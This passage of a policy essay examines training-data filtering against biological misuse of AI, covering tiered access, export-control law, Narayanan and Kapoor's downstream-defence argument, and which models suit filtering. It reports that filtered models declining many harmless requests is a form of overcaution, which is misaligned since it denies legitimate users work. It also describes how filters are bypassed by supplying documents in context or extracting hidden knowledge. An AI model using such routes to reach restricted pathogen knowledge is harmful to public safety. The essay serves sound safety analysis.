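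A developer can combine tiered access with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted customer is using it. Maiwald and colleagues describe confining the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part for most users and keep it for a few. Both methods put the dangerous material in one place, where the company can restrict access to it, and both work only while the company keeps control of that material.

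Access rules can also apply earlier, to the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2026 that governments and databases grade pathogen data by how much they would add to a model's dangerous abilities, and restrict access more tightly at higher grades. Results for protein models give this some support. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some families of viruses, the models did worse on those families and about as well as before on the others. A developer probably could not make up for one family's missing data by collecting more on related families, at least for models of this type.

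The scheme could do little about sequences that have been in public databases for years. It would apply mainly to new measurements, such as results from experiments on what makes a pathogen more harmful, which only a few laboratories hold before publication. For these, graded access offers a middle way that was missing in the dispute over the bird flu papers, because a database's operators could check vaccine researchers and then give them access.

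### A model as technical assistance

The supplier regimes already control technical assistance, such as a consultant's help with a listed item, and a model that guides a stranger through the same task provides much the same help. But developers train models largely on publicly available text, which the public-domain exemption leaves uncontrolled. A regime that exempts this text has no obvious reason to control a model trained on it.

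Whether the exemption covers a model's answer depends on what it protects. If it protects facts, an answer that contains only published facts is exempt, however useful the selection. If it protects only what somebody has made available, the case is less clear, because a model's answer to one person's problem may never have appeared anywhere. The same uncertainty applies to a consultant who learned everything from textbooks and is paid to judge which facts explain why a client's machine keeps failing.

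The uplift trials measure this difference because their comparison groups could search the internet, so any extra success with a model went beyond what people achieved by searching. A regulator who wanted to treat some models as technical assistance would need evidence like this, because encyclopedias also discuss sensitive subjects.

The EU's rule on technical assistance applies only if the provider has learned that the help may serve a weapons programme. A company with millions of anonymous customers knows this about almost none of them, but it may find out when its classifier flags a conversation. Unless the law also requires monitoring, a developer that monitors its customers carefully could therefore have legal duties that a careless one avoids. The developer of an open-weight model never sees its users' conversations, and weights published without restriction seem to fall under the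 exemption for published information, much as a journal article does. The American rule on weights also excluded open models.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) propose shifting export controls to training data. They think the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that withholding weights achieves little because people can recover training data and copy a model's behaviour through its answers. American export law already covers information as well as goods, so they suggest extending it to more data with military uses. Their main concern is personal data, which commercial models absorb in bulk and which armies could use to find and target people. They consider the debate about weapons of mass destruction too narrow and partly hypothetical.

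The argument is much stronger where a few organisations hold the data, as with military records or unpublished experiments, than where developers collected the data from public websites, since others have copies. Weights can be copied too, so a government that doubts it can contain them should also doubt that it can contain widely copied data.

Filtering by a developer's own choice raises none of these legal problems. It leaves the public-domain exemption intact, because people can still read an article that a company omits from its training data. The legal position would be different if a government ordered the omission. In the United States, the government might then have to answer the prior-restraint argument that the encryption cases left open.

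### What filtering cannot reach

Filtering training data doesn't stop a user from pasting a document into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a summary of the paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of the subject made them much worse at using the summaries. No combination of methods worked when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the text.

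They reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for an expert, but a novice may be able to find a paper and not understand it, and a good model can explain it. Models now also search the web by themselves, so the user may not have to find the paper.

A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect in Evo 2. Without retraining it, they extracted predictions about human viruses from its internal calculations that were about as accurate as those from a model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues found that training on non-viral proteins alone recovered only part of the missing ability with viral proteins, which they take as a sign that the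 models depended mainly on data from the viruses themselves.

How well filtering works probably depends on the kind of knowledge removed. A model can work out a missing general principle from others it has learned, so one that is good at physics can derive results that follow from the physics it knows. It cannot work out the outcome of an experiment or the sequence of a particular virus by reasoning alone. O'Brien and colleagues similarly expect filtering to work for precise facts that appear in few documents and to fail for general tendencies such as rudeness. Because these experiments used small models, they may overstate how durable filtering would be in frontier models. Nobody has published a comparable test on models that reason as well as those of 2026.

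Filtering harms people who have good reasons to ask about the filtered subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's performance in chemistry and biology, and every method Glarou and Jaggi compared made the model worse at biology when the target was medicine. A model that produces random DNA when asked for a virus does not help a vaccine laboratory. Filtering can also weaken defences. A company might want its model to recognise which questions about pathogens are alarming, and a model that never learned the subject may do this badly. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.

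Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. Unexpectedly, the token-filtered models learned this better than the unfiltered model, and they still answered other questions normally. Document filtering did not have this benefit, and the document-filtered models declined many harmless requests.

### The case for defending downstream

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, at the point where someone tries to do harm. A model rarely has the information to judge a request. Someone asking for help with a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords, and the text can be the same. The email provider can see who is sending the email and to how many people, and can block it.

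They also doubt that governments can keep capable models scarce, since the knowledge of how to build them is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They argue that a policy that relies on scarcity fails all at once when one good model gets out, and by then society may have neglected its other defences. They also object that the licences such a policy needs would concentrate the technology in a few companies, and they would rather spend the effort on making institutions resilient, with AI helping the defenders.

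The history of encryption controls supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of scarcity. Their argument is strongest for crimes such as fraud and hacking, where attacks are frequent, defenders learn from each one, and most damage is repairable. But few people have attempted biological attacks, so defenders get little practice, and one success could be a disaster. The main downstream defence would be DNA screening, which still has large gaps, followed by disease surveillance and vaccines, which act only after people have fallen ill. This is a reason to fix the screening, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want, and to keep whatever protection a model can offer until the gaps are closed.

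The conflict is smaller than it looks if filtering stays voluntary and takes little computation. Their objection applies fully to rules that would ban open-weight models or license their developers. It applies much less to a company that uses 1% of its computation to remove papers about dangerous pathogens from its training data, as long as nobody treats this filtering as a reason to relax other precautions.

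### Which systems suit filtering

Filtering the training data helps open-weight language models most. Their developers can't monitor users or close accounts, and unlearning barely survives retraining, so filtering is the only one of the three methods that still has some effect after release. It won't stop a team with its own data and engineers, but a person without engineering skills can't get the knowledge just by downloading the model, and honest users won't restore it by accident.

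Narrow scientific models also suit filtering, because a developer can define what to leave out more exactly than for ordinary text. The developer can exclude viruses by their biological classification, whereas deciding which paragraphs of text are dangerous takes judgment. Many users of these models study plants, bacteria or human proteins, so they lose almost nothing when viral data is left out. However, the missing sequences are public and the models are small, so a competent biologist can train a model on them for very little money. Filtering these models would do more if laboratories and databases also restricted new data of the most sensitive kinds before any developer had trained on it.

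Filtering training data makes least sense for a company's most capable private model. Vetted biologists and security researchers want the model's full knowledge, and a company that has filtered some of it out can't give it to them without adding the material separately. The company can also change classifiers and tiered access within days when a new danger appears, while a new filter has to wait for the next model. But private weights can be stolen, and a thief would get an unfiltered model's full knowledge without the classifiers.
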